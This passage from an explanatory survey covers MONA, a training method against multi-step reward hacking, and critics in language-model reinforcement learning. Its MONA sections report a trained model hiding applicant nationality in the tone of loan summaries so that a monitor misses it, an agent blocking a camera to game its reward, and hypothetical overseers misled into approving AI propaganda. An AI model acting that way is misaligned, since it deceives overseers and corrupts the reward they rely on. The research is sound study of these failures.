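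The cut changes the target of PPO's critic. For an uncut episode with the same rewards, the one-step target would be

r + rᴬ + γV(s′)

In a one-step sub-episode, s′ counts as a terminal state with a value of 0, so the target is r + rᴬ. The critic learns the average of this sum in each state, and PPO uses that average only as a baseline for judging whether an action did better or worse than usual. In the two-action task, a learner that takes A and B equally often has a baseline of (1 + 7.29)/2, or about 4.15. The TD error is then about 3.15 for B and −3.15 for A, so training makes B more likely. PPO normally adds later TD errors as well, but that sum also stops at the end of the sub-episode.

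*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that the published PPO settings include γ = 1. This discount factor weights all future rewards equally, so the learner is myopic only because the cuts remove those rewards. For this to work, the program must treat each cut as a real ending. Some reinforcement learning programs treat an episode that reaches a time limit as unfinished and add γV(s′) to its last target. If a program did this at every cut, the critic would again carry later rewards back to earlier actions, and the learner would no longer be myopic.

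Sub-episodes can also be longer than one step. If a program cuts the recording every four steps, the first action in each sub-episode gets credit for four rewards and the last for only one. With longer sub-episodes, it also matters where the approval is added. Heath's formula adds up the approvals of all steps within the horizon. If the approvals are state values, this counts the same future several times. Suppose the agent in Camera Dropbox is one move from scoring and has a horizon of two. Scoring immediately earns 0.99 and ends the episode. Stepping away and back earns 0.97 + 0.98 = 1.95, so the agent prefers to delay scoring. Farquhar and colleagues' formula avoids this by adding a single approval at the end of the horizon, like the value estimate in an n-step return, but their appendix describes adding the approval to the reward before running M backups.

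### Two theorems about ideal approval

In Theorems C.3 and C.4, Farquhar and colleagues show how well a one-step learner can do in a long task under two kinds of approval. They compare policies by their return in the base task, which has the reward r and no approval.

In Theorem C.3, the approval is γE[V\*(s′)], where V\* is the value function of the best possible policy. The one-step learner then finds a policy that is optimal over the full horizon:

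1. The learner's score for an action is r(s, a) + γE[V\*(s′)], which is the definition of the optimal action value Q\*(s, a).
2. Its policy π therefore takes the action with the highest Q\* in every state, and this highest value equals V\*(s).
3. When π chooses the actions, V\*(s) = E[r + γV\*(s′)] in every state.
4. The repeated substitution used earlier for fixed points turns the right side into the sum of π's discounted rewards, so V\*(s) is exactly the return of π.

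Theorem C.4 replaces V\* with the value function Vμ of some expert policy μ, which need not be optimal. The learner then does at least as well as the expert from every state:

1. The score for an action is now Qμ(s, a), the return from taking a once and following the expert afterwards.
2. The learner picks the action with the highest score, which is at least the score of the expert's own choice, and that score is Vμ(s).
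3. So Vμ(s) ≤ E[r + γVμ(s′)] when the learner chooses the action.
4. The same inequality holds in s′ and every later state, so the same substitution shows that Vμ(s) is at most the learner's own return.

This applies the policy improvement theorem once. In the two-action task, suppose the expert always takes A and earns 1. The agent has no choices after B, so the expert's value for the next state is still 8.1, and B's approval is 7.29. The MONA learner chooses B, while a learner that imitated the expert would keep taking A.

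With fixed approval, MONA stops after the first improvement, which may not be enough. In the earlier recommender example with two screens, most of the gain came only with the second round of retraining.

Both theorems measure success by r, even if r is flawed. In Camera Dropbox, the optimal policy for the observed reward blocks the camera. If the approval came from that policy's value function, Theorem C.3 would guarantee that the one-step learner also blocks the camera. MONA's safety therefore depends on which value function supplies the approval, even with a one-step horizon.

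### Loan applications and a frozen decision-maker

A third experiment shows how approval can reintroduce hacking. A language model summarizes an invented loan application, then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. It should ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor lowers the reward for summaries that mention it. But Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

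The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above that level without alerting the monitor. It had learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, for example by stressing missing information. Changing only the nationality in each application sharply lowered the model's score, which confirms that nationality was affecting its decisions. With MONA, the score stayed close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

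The monitor seems to have mattered little. The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary learner still hid nationality in the tone. The model also didn't learn to write useful summaries from the approval. Lindner suggested to Filan that writing them was easy without training, because the applications were short and the model could repeat almost everything in them.

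The researchers then tried approval based on outcomes. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The method resembles decoupled approval, which *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed for agents that can influence their own feedback. Because the frozen model made the decision, the learner couldn't coordinate with its own future decisions, and it still optimized one step at a time. Yet it soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, because the tone influenced the frozen model's decisions.

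Theorem C.4 predicts this result. The reward from a frozen model's decision is a sample of the frozen policy's Q-value, so one-step optimization improves on that policy as measured by the reward, and here it did so by learning the hack.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six constructions, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the approval arises | Multi-step hacks it can still reward |
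|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | very few, since the overseer would have to plan the hack |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | those that look useful in advance |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | those that the predictor foresees but doesn't report as hacks |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | those that the overseer completes without noticing |
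| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | any that work in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer does the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning | all that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards |

The prediction market shows how a better forecast can be more dangerous. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would earn that reward.

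A critic's place on this list depends on its training targets. A critic trained on the agent's own outcomes in the real environment belongs in the last row, because adding its estimate γV(s′) to the reward and optimizing for one step gives the same target as ordinary TD learning. A critic trained on an earlier policy's outcomes works more like the frozen loan model. It can't reward coordination with the learner's future behaviour, but it passes on the value of every hack that the earlier policy completed, even by accident. Repeatedly retraining this critic on the newest policy, as in the recommender argument, moves it toward the last row. A network trained to reproduce an overseer's forecasts belongs in the second row, although it may look identical to the other critics and give the same numbers in most states.

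The approval in Camera Dropbox doesn't fit neatly into the list. The researchers calculated it exactly from what happens in the grid, so it depends on outcomes. But they scored those outcomes with the reward they actually wanted, and approval based on outcomes is dangerous only where the measured reward is wrong.

### Approval from a trained classifier

Heath tried to fill in part of this range by replacing the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. He trained two simple classifiers on sampled trajectories, one to predict the probability that the agent would behave as intended and the other to predict the probability that it would hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

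| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from result files that the MONA team had released, so they confirm what the original runs found, but he didn't rerun those experiments. The last row comes from his own pilot runs, the best of which had only 1,536 steps of experience (about 31 full-length episodes), compared with about a million steps in the original runs. Most settings had only one run, and Heath worked alone, using language models to help write and run the code.

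Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The 0% hacking rate is therefore almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Longer training might lead to the intended behaviour or to hacking. The classifiers also needed examples in which someone had already identified the hack, whereas MONA is attractive mainly because it should work against hacks that nobody can recognize.

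### Ngo's objection

In 2020, before MONA was named, Richard Ngo argued that myopic training has no clear safety advantage. The best possible feedback for a myopic learner is the optimal Q-function, because it gives the long-run value of every action. But a learner trained on those values has the same best policies as an ordinary learner trained on the underlying reward, and both benefit from working out the distant consequences of their actions.

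The equivalence works in the other direction too. Let M(s, a) be any one-step feedback, including the immediate reward, and define a reward

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γE[maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)]

Moving the last term to the left gives M(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)], the equation that defines the optimal Q-function for R. So a myopic learner trained on M has the same optimal policies as an ordinary learner that maximizes the discounted sum of R. In the two-action task, suppose the overseer dislikes B and gives it a total of 0.5 instead of 7.29, with all later feedback unchanged. Then R for B is 0.5 − 0.9 × 8.1 = −6.79. An ordinary learner with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 6.79 for B would choose A, as the myopic learner does.

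The equivalence assumes that the agent can't influence the feedback process. If it can tamper with later rewards, an ordinary learner has an incentive to work toward doing so, but a myopic learner doesn't. Mistakes in the feedback also affect more of an ordinary learner's choices. Suppose someone accidentally attaches a reward of 10 to a harmless-looking state that takes 20 steps to reach. At γ = 0.9, this adds about 1.2 to the value of setting out for that state, which is more than the reward for A. The same mistake in one-step feedback affects only the choice in the state where it occurs. To mislead a myopic learner over 20 steps, the overseer would have to make a mistake at every step.

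Ngo thought this could easily happen. An overseer who judges actions by imagining their results can make the same mistake at every step. Filan described Ngo's example of an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining the finished book, which contains propaganda in favour of AI. If the overseer finds the imagined propaganda persuasive, or notices only that the book will sell, they approve the first paragraph and each one after it.

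Lindner agreed that such a policy could be optimal under MONA but thought training was unlikely to find it, because training changes a policy in small steps and each step toward the propaganda would need to raise approval right away. Filan answered with a case in which each step does raise approval. An AI that designs chemicals produces one that is slightly toxic and makes people feel good. The overseer approves of it now because they predict they will like it later, and training moves toward stronger versions. Lindner had no reply to this story, but he saw it as a case of outcome reward leaking into the approval.

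They agreed that the dangerous overseer is one who foresees the high reward but not the bad way it comes about. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the preparations for a hack, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it. Lindner considered the dangerous case less likely than the other two, although he accepted that a prediction market could produce it. Nobody has measured how common it is, so this part of the dispute rests on intuition.

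Ngo's other complaint was that forecasting is much harder than looking at results. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may reduce performance. Their example is AlphaGo's Move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first took the move for a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously as soon as they saw it. He suggested training a Go program using a strong amateur's value function as the approval signal, to see how far the program could surpass the amateur. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring instead of MONA.

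### Myopic training and myopic reasoning

Ngo's argument also separates myopic training from myopic reasoning. Training is myopic if its target contains no rewards from later steps. This doesn't imply that the trained system reasons myopically, that is, chooses actions without considering later consequences.

A table can store the approval of 7.29 for B without storing anything about what follows B. A large neural network might produce the same number by predicting the next three states and the reward at the end. Both fit their one-step targets perfectly, so training on those targets does not favor the table's method. If the approval comes from a careful overseer, predicting what the overseer foresees may even be the easiest way for a network to fit the targets.

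Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to prevent such reasoning. A language model may already pursue long-range goals from its earlier training, and MONA only avoids further rewarding multi-step hacks. In Camera Dropbox, however, MONA also removed an existing hack. Starting from a policy that always hacked, it did this in about as many training steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch. But that policy lost approval every time it moved toward the camera. Training would have nothing to correct in a system that behaved as the overseer wished throughout training and hacked only afterwards.

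### Human feedback that already contains a forecast

MONA relies on overseers to account for future outcomes in their feedback, but people often do this without being asked. A trainer who praises a dog for walking toward its basket is rewarding progress before the dog arrives. An algorithm that treats this praise as an ordinary reward and sums it over time counts future outcomes twice.

Suppose the agent in the two-action task can also wait in the last state before the reward of 10. At γ = 0.9, moving on is worth 10 and waiting one step is worth 9. A trainer who gives these values as feedback has ranked the actions correctly, and a learner with γ = 0 moves on. But a learner with γ = 0.9 that treats the feedback as reward can earn 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 by waiting forever, so it never collects the 10. With the same feedback, any learner with a discount factor above 0.1 also waits forever.

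TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, avoids this problem. It learns to predict a human trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up later feedback. In later work, Knox and Stone found that high discount factors can lead an agent to avoid the goal of an episodic task, because trainers give more praise than criticism and reaching the goal ends the praise.

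COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, interprets feedback as an advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour in that state. This fits how trainers praise an action less once the learner performs it regularly.

The same confusion can arise when people compare two short clips of behaviour instead of giving scores. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, consider the case where people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that falls less short of the best possible behaviour. They argue that the learned "reward function" is then approximately the advantage function of the optimal policy.

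Mistaking an optimal advantage for a reward does less harm than mistaking a Q-value for one. In the waiting example, the advantage is 0 for moving on and −1 for waiting, so waiting only accumulates losses, and the learner moves on at any discount factor. But the learned numbers may all be too high by the same amount, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't detect this. If they are 1.2 too high, moving on earns 1.2 once and waiting earns 0.2 on every step. A learner with γ = 0.9 then waits, because waiting forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, which is more than 1.2. A learner with γ = 0 still moves on, because adding the same constant to every action's score doesn't change which action scores highest.

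Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy have also studied the confusion of reward with value, which they describe as treating means as ends. In one proposal, they assume that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, the reward within the clip plus their own estimate of what will follow. A person who wrongly expects a good future after a clip will therefore prefer it. Under this model, a learner can infer the person's goals separately from their forecast, even when the forecast is wrong.

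## Critics in language-model training: value over thousands of tokens

MONA adds a forecast to the reward of every step. But when developers train a language model to reason or to act as an agent, they usually give it only one reward, after the last word. A response to a mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) before a program checks the final answer and returns, for example, 1 or 0. The learner then has to work out which of those tokens helped, with or without a critic.

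### A critic for every token

The usual training method that uses a critic is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Developers usually set the discount factor γ to 1, so the reward is not discounted, however long the response is. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of a partial response is the chance that the model will get the answer right from there.

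The critic is typically a second language model that outputs a number instead of a word. It reads a finished response once and estimates the value at every token, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes. A reward model scores only the complete response and stays fixed during training, while the critic has to be updated as the policy changes.

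From the critic's estimates, PPO calculates an advantage Â for each token. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Â)

where clip keeps ρ within the given range. At ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good token by more than 20% brings no further gain, so a single batch can't change the policy very much.

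The advantage comes from generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a method from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015):

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δ is the one-step TD error, and the sum equals the lambda-return minus V(Sₜ). With γ = 1 and no reward before the end, every TD error except the last is the change in the critic's estimate from one token to the next. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the final reward minus the current estimate. At the common setting λ = 0.95, a TD error 100 tokens later has a weight of about 0.006, and one 1,000 tokens later about 5 × 10⁻²³. Over such distances, the outcome can effectively affect a token's advantage only through the critic.

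Suppose a 3,000-token response ends with the right answer. At token 500, the model makes a substitution that raises its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6. The table shows the advantages of four tokens under two critics, one whose estimate rises to 0.6 immediately and one whose estimate stays at 0.3.

| Critic | λ | Token 400 | Token 500 | Token 1,000 | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
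| Flat | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Accurate | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Flat | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

At λ = 0.95, the decisive token gets its credit from the jump in the critic's estimate, 2,500 tokens before the reward. With a flat critic it gets practically none, and only the last few dozen tokens get much credit, even though γ is 1. At λ = 1, the decisive token gets credit with either critic, but so does token 400, which did not help. Token 400's credit cancels out over many responses, because it gets 0.7 in the 30% that succeed and −0.3 in the rest, but it adds noise in a small batch.

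### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) examined a failure of PPO when training a model to write a long chain of thought, the reasoning before its answer. They used a 32-billion-parameter model and problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The program that checked the answers did not favor short responses, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages and found that they were too high, especially for early tokens.

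One cause was initializing the critic from a reward model, a common choice because both turn text into a score. But a reward model is trained to score finished responses and tends to give lower scores to unfinished ones. As a critic, it gives estimates that rise along the response even when nothing has improved. If they rise by 0.001 per token, each TD error is 0.001 too high, and at λ = 0.95 this adds about 0.02 to the advantage of every token except the last few dozen. Training then favours what the model writes early, and the long reasoning disappears. The wrong starting values damage a good policy before the critic can adapt, as with the pessimistic critics in robot fine-tuning.

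The other cause was the critic's training target, which was itself a lambda-return with λ = 0.95. A thousand tokens before the end, this target consists almost entirely of the critic's own estimates. Each target carries value back 20 tokens on average, and PPO calculates the targets once per batch, much as a DQN takes them from a frozen copy. With a table of values, the reward would therefore need about 400 batches to travel back 8,000 tokens. A network may be faster, but its early targets still contain almost no actual reward.

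Yuan and colleagues made two changes and called the result VC-PPO. Before training the policy, they held it fixed and trained the critic on the final rewards of its responses. They also set λ = 1 for the critic, so that its targets are the final rewards, and kept λ below 1 for the policy. The critic thus learns about distant outcomes by Monte Carlo learning, and bootstrapping carries this information to the policy.

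With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, PPO solved 5.6% of the AIME problems, GRPO, which has no critic, solved 35.8%, and VC-PPO solved 41.9%. At about 16,000 tokens, GRPO solved 38.9% and VC-PPO solved 48.8%. The length of the critic's pretraining also affected the results. After 100 steps of policy training, the score was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150. Pretraining for 150 steps may have led to overfitting.

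The most informative experiment varied the policy's λ while the critic's stayed at 1:

| Policy's λ | Weight of a TD error 1,000 tokens later | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 41.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 29.4% |

The policy learned better with almost no direct weight on distant outcomes than with full weight on them. This is good evidence that the critic's estimates contained useful information about long-range value, and that the noise at λ = 1 hurt learning.

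A version with critic pretraining but a single λ also scored 29.4%, and two of its other three scores match the last row of the table exactly. It may therefore have used λ = 1 throughout, in which case it doesn't test the decay of the reward in the critic's targets. Yuan and colleagues' claim that the policy can use any critic without additional bias holds only for the estimate that the advantage subtracts, because that estimate is the same for every possible next token. When λ is below 1, the advantage also includes later estimates, and errors in those bias the policy, as the collapse shows.

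### A λ that depends on the length of the response

With λ fixed at 0.95, GAE looks about 20 tokens ahead whether the response has 200 tokens or 20,000. *VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, ties the policy's λ to the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

The average reach, 1/(1−λ), is then αl. VAPO uses α = 0.05, so the reach is 5% of the response's length. This gives λ = 0.95 for a 400-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one.

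Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that, in a long response, the final TD error has a weight of about e^(−1/α) in the first token's advantage. At α = 0.05 this weight is 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is negligible, though far larger than the 10⁻²²³ that λ = 0.95 would give after 10,000 tokens. Early tokens in VAPO therefore get nearly all their long-range credit from the critic.

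VAPO combines seven changes to PPO. The table shows the AIME 2024 score after removing each one:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without a higher upper limit on ρ | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token in the loss | 53 |
| Without extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
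| Without several responses per prompt | 55 |
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| DAPO, a method without a critic | 50 |

Removing the three changes that concern the critic or λ causes the largest losses. The losses from removing each of the seven changes add up to 123 points, but VAPO gains only 55 over plain PPO, so the changes must depend on one another. For example, a better λ can't help much if the critic has already ruined the policy. VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO also overstates the critic's contribution, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate correct responses, and without that training the lead is 4 points.

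### Training without a critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, replaces the critic with a comparison. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses and gives every token in response i the advantage

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ

where rᵢ is the response's reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight responses are correct, every token in those two has an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the other six has −0.58.

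GRPO is a form of Monte Carlo learning. It applies the outcome to the first token at full weight, without using value estimates, so removing the critic doesn't make the training short-horizon. If all of the critic's estimates were instead set to 0 in PPO, with λ left at 0.95, the advantage would be the final reward multiplied by 0.95 once for each remaining step. This is the same as discounting at γ = 0.95, and early tokens would get almost no training signal.

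GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so a mistake that the model later corrects gets as much credit as the correction. Only comparisons across many responses show that the mistake hurts. If every response in the group has the same reward, all advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

According to Wei and colleagues, developers of open-source models largely abandoned critics after R1. They cited the memory a critic needs, the complexity it adds to the code, and its unreliable estimates.

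### How well critics see the distant outcome

The concern about reliability has some support. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) compares a critic's estimates with the success rates of many continuations sampled from the same partial response. In a PPO run on mathematics problems, the success rates changed sharply within a response while the critic's estimates stayed comparatively flat, which the paper calls value flattening. One explanation it gives is that neighbouring states differ by a single token, so much of the critic's training data is redundant. At a low λ, such a critic gives early tokens little credit, as the flat critic did at λ = 0.95 in the earlier table.

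*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested PPO critics on agent tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and WebShop, an online shopping simulation. The critics' predictions of the return became less accurate for decisions further from the end of the task. Their ability to pick the better of two actions also declined, and was close to chance for the most distant decisions. A critic can predict a task's overall chance of success fairly well and still be unable to pick the better action, because the value of a single action may differ only slightly from that of the alternatives.

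Some of the noise comes from the training data. If a response hits the length limit before the model gives an answer, its reward may not reflect the quality of the reasoning. *EasyPPO* (2026) leaves these responses out when it updates the policy but keeps them for the critic. When it trains the critic, it also gives less weight to prompts whose rewards vary widely.

### Critics that evaluate whole turns

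An agent that talks to a person or uses software writes many responses in one task. A token-level critic with one-step targets would have to carry value back through every token of them. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) shortened this path by treating each response as a single action.

ArCHer learns two value functions over turns. The target for Q(s, a) is r + γV(s′), where a is everything the agent writes in one turn and s′ is the conversation after the reply. A target network supplies V(s′). V(s) learns the average Q-value of the turns the current policy would write in state s. Both value functions can train on old conversations as well as new ones.

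The policy still writes one token at a time. After it finishes a turn, every token in the turn receives the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s), and the policy can be updated without a reply from the environment. An update on a single turn therefore reflects the expected outcome of the whole conversation. This signal can reward multi-step hacks, as can approval in MONA when it is based on the agent's own outcomes.

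Zhou and colleagues tested this in a game of Twenty Questions, in which the agent has to identify a hidden word from 157 possibilities. The agent loses 1 point per turn until it names the word. Clever and useless questions both earn −1, so a learner with γ = 0 and no critic can't distinguish them. Suppose a clever question leads to 9 more penalties on average and a useless one to 12. Without discounting, their Q-values are −10 and −13. If the policy asks each half the time, V is −11.5, and the advantages (Q − V) are 1.5 and −1.5.

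ArCHer reached an average return of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while token-level PPO needed more than 100,000. The policy was GPT-2, a small model by current standards, and the learning curves show the median of three runs. ArCHer also reuses old conversations, while PPO discards them after each update, so the turn-level critic alone doesn't explain the hundredfold difference.

Like ArCHer, the earlier method CHAI trains a turn-level critic on stored conversations, but its policy doesn't learn from the critic. CHAI samples five possible turns from this fixed policy and uses the one with the highest Q-value. It often improved faster than ArCHer at first but ended up worse, probably because it could choose only among the turns that the fixed policy proposed.

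Zhou and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound in which the error in a token-level critic's advantages is γ√L times the error in a turn-level critic's advantages, where L is the maximum number of tokens per turn. At L = 64 and γ = 0.95, this factor is 7.6.

After training, researchers still use critics to choose among sampled actions. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) builds on work that did this for mathematics and software engineering. As in the YouTube recommender, the choice is greedy, but the Q-values account for later steps.

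### Agents with hundreds of turns

Some recent systems for much longer tasks have gone back to token-level critics. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAO, which uses a critic so that it needs only one attempt per task and can train on each attempt as soon as it ends. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in a group, and by then the policy may have changed several times.

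Between two turns, the agent reads text that it didn't write, such as the output of a command. SAO skips this text when it calculates advantages. The TD error for the last token of a turn is

δ = r + γV(first token of the next turn) − V(last token of this turn)

so value passes directly from one turn to the one before it. Hou and colleagues also tried estimating one value per step of the task instead of one per token, which worked less well. This doesn't contradict ArCHer's results, since SAO uses much larger models and a critic with extensive pretraining.

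On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, attempts could last up to 300 turns. A 30-billion-parameter model solved 23.0% of the problems before training, 27.0% after training with an improved version of GRPO, and 29.8% after training with SAO. SAO updates its critic twice for every policy update and keeps the critic's attention layers fixed. Training with VAPO's recipe collapsed in the same asynchronous setting.

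*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3.5 to work in a computer terminal, where some tasks took more than 300 commands. The critic started from an earlier training phase and had a learning rate 30 times the policy's. The reward was the number of checks that the agent's work passed. The model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. This reward may explain much of the gain, because an earlier run that rewarded only complete success never improved on the starting model.

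The critics in SAO and T1 bootstrap less than VAPO's. SAO uses VAPO's formula for λ with α = 1.5 instead of 0.05, which gives the final TD error a weight of about 0.51 at the first token of a long attempt. T1 sets both γ and λ to 1, so each token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that token. T1's critic reduces noise, but the final reward would affect the first command's update even without it.

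SAO and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) also train the critic on final outcomes instead of bootstrapped targets. Using one response per prompt, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* matched or beat group-based methods on mathematics and on tasks with a scoring guide, though this comparison doesn't count the critic's extra computation. However, *Start Classifying* (2026) describes bootstrapped targets as typical.

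### When a critic is worth its cost

Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Their explanation starts from the direction of the policy update. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine between this direction and the ideal one is approximately

c/√(1 + ν/B)

where ν measures the noise and c is the cosine that remains when the batch is so large that the noise averages out. A cosine of 1 means that the directions are identical. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic can lower both numbers.

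For example, suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 100 responses per batch, the cosine is 0.33 for PPO and 0.16 for GRPO. With 10,000, GRPO's is higher, at 0.85 against 0.78, because the larger batch reduces the noise in both methods but doesn't correct the bias in PPO's critic.

The results broadly followed this pattern. On short mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses. GRPO beat the PPO version that bootstrapped most (α = 0.1) with batches of at least 1,024 responses, and tied with the other PPO versions at the largest batch size. On terminal tasks of up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and all methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048.

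The critic also saved computation in small batches. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per batch matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours rather than 342. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO using 18% to 29% less computation. Each terminal result comes from a single training run. PPO's critic also had access to the hidden tests for each task, so the advantage may be smaller where no such information exists. *Le Critique* (2026) also studies critics that receive information hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution.

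In simulated control tasks, longer episodes made GRPO's updates noisier, and GRPO needed larger batches to catch up with PPO. PPO with λ = 1, which doesn't bootstrap, scored almost the same as PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. So the critic was useful there because it provided a good estimate to subtract from the final reward, not because of bootstrapping.

### Reusable critics and what companies disclose

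A critic normally needs retraining for each new policy. *V0* (2026) avoids this by giving the value model a list of problems and the policy's past results on them. From these, the value model can predict the policy's chance of solving a new problem, with no further training of its own. *V0.5* (2026) uses this prediction as a starting point when there are too few responses for a reliable group average. These models estimate value only at the prompt, so they can replace GRPO's group average but can't show which token or turn helped.

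In late 2026, critics are back in use for long agent tasks but have not replaced critic-free training. *ClawGym II* (2026) treats PPO, which uses a critic, and GRPO, which does not, as the two mainstream choices for agents. *EAU* (2026) trains its agent with a critic but notes that recent work on language models mainly does not use one.

A few companies have disclosed that they train models with critics. Hou and colleagues state that SAO helped train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, although the SWE-bench scores above come from a much smaller model. Yuan and colleagues report that ByteDance used VC-PPO in an internal model that scored 74 on AIME, but they don't identify the model. Tencent's account of T1 is the most detailed and includes failed runs. None of these disclosures covers agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they don't establish how common it is to train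 the most capable models with critics.
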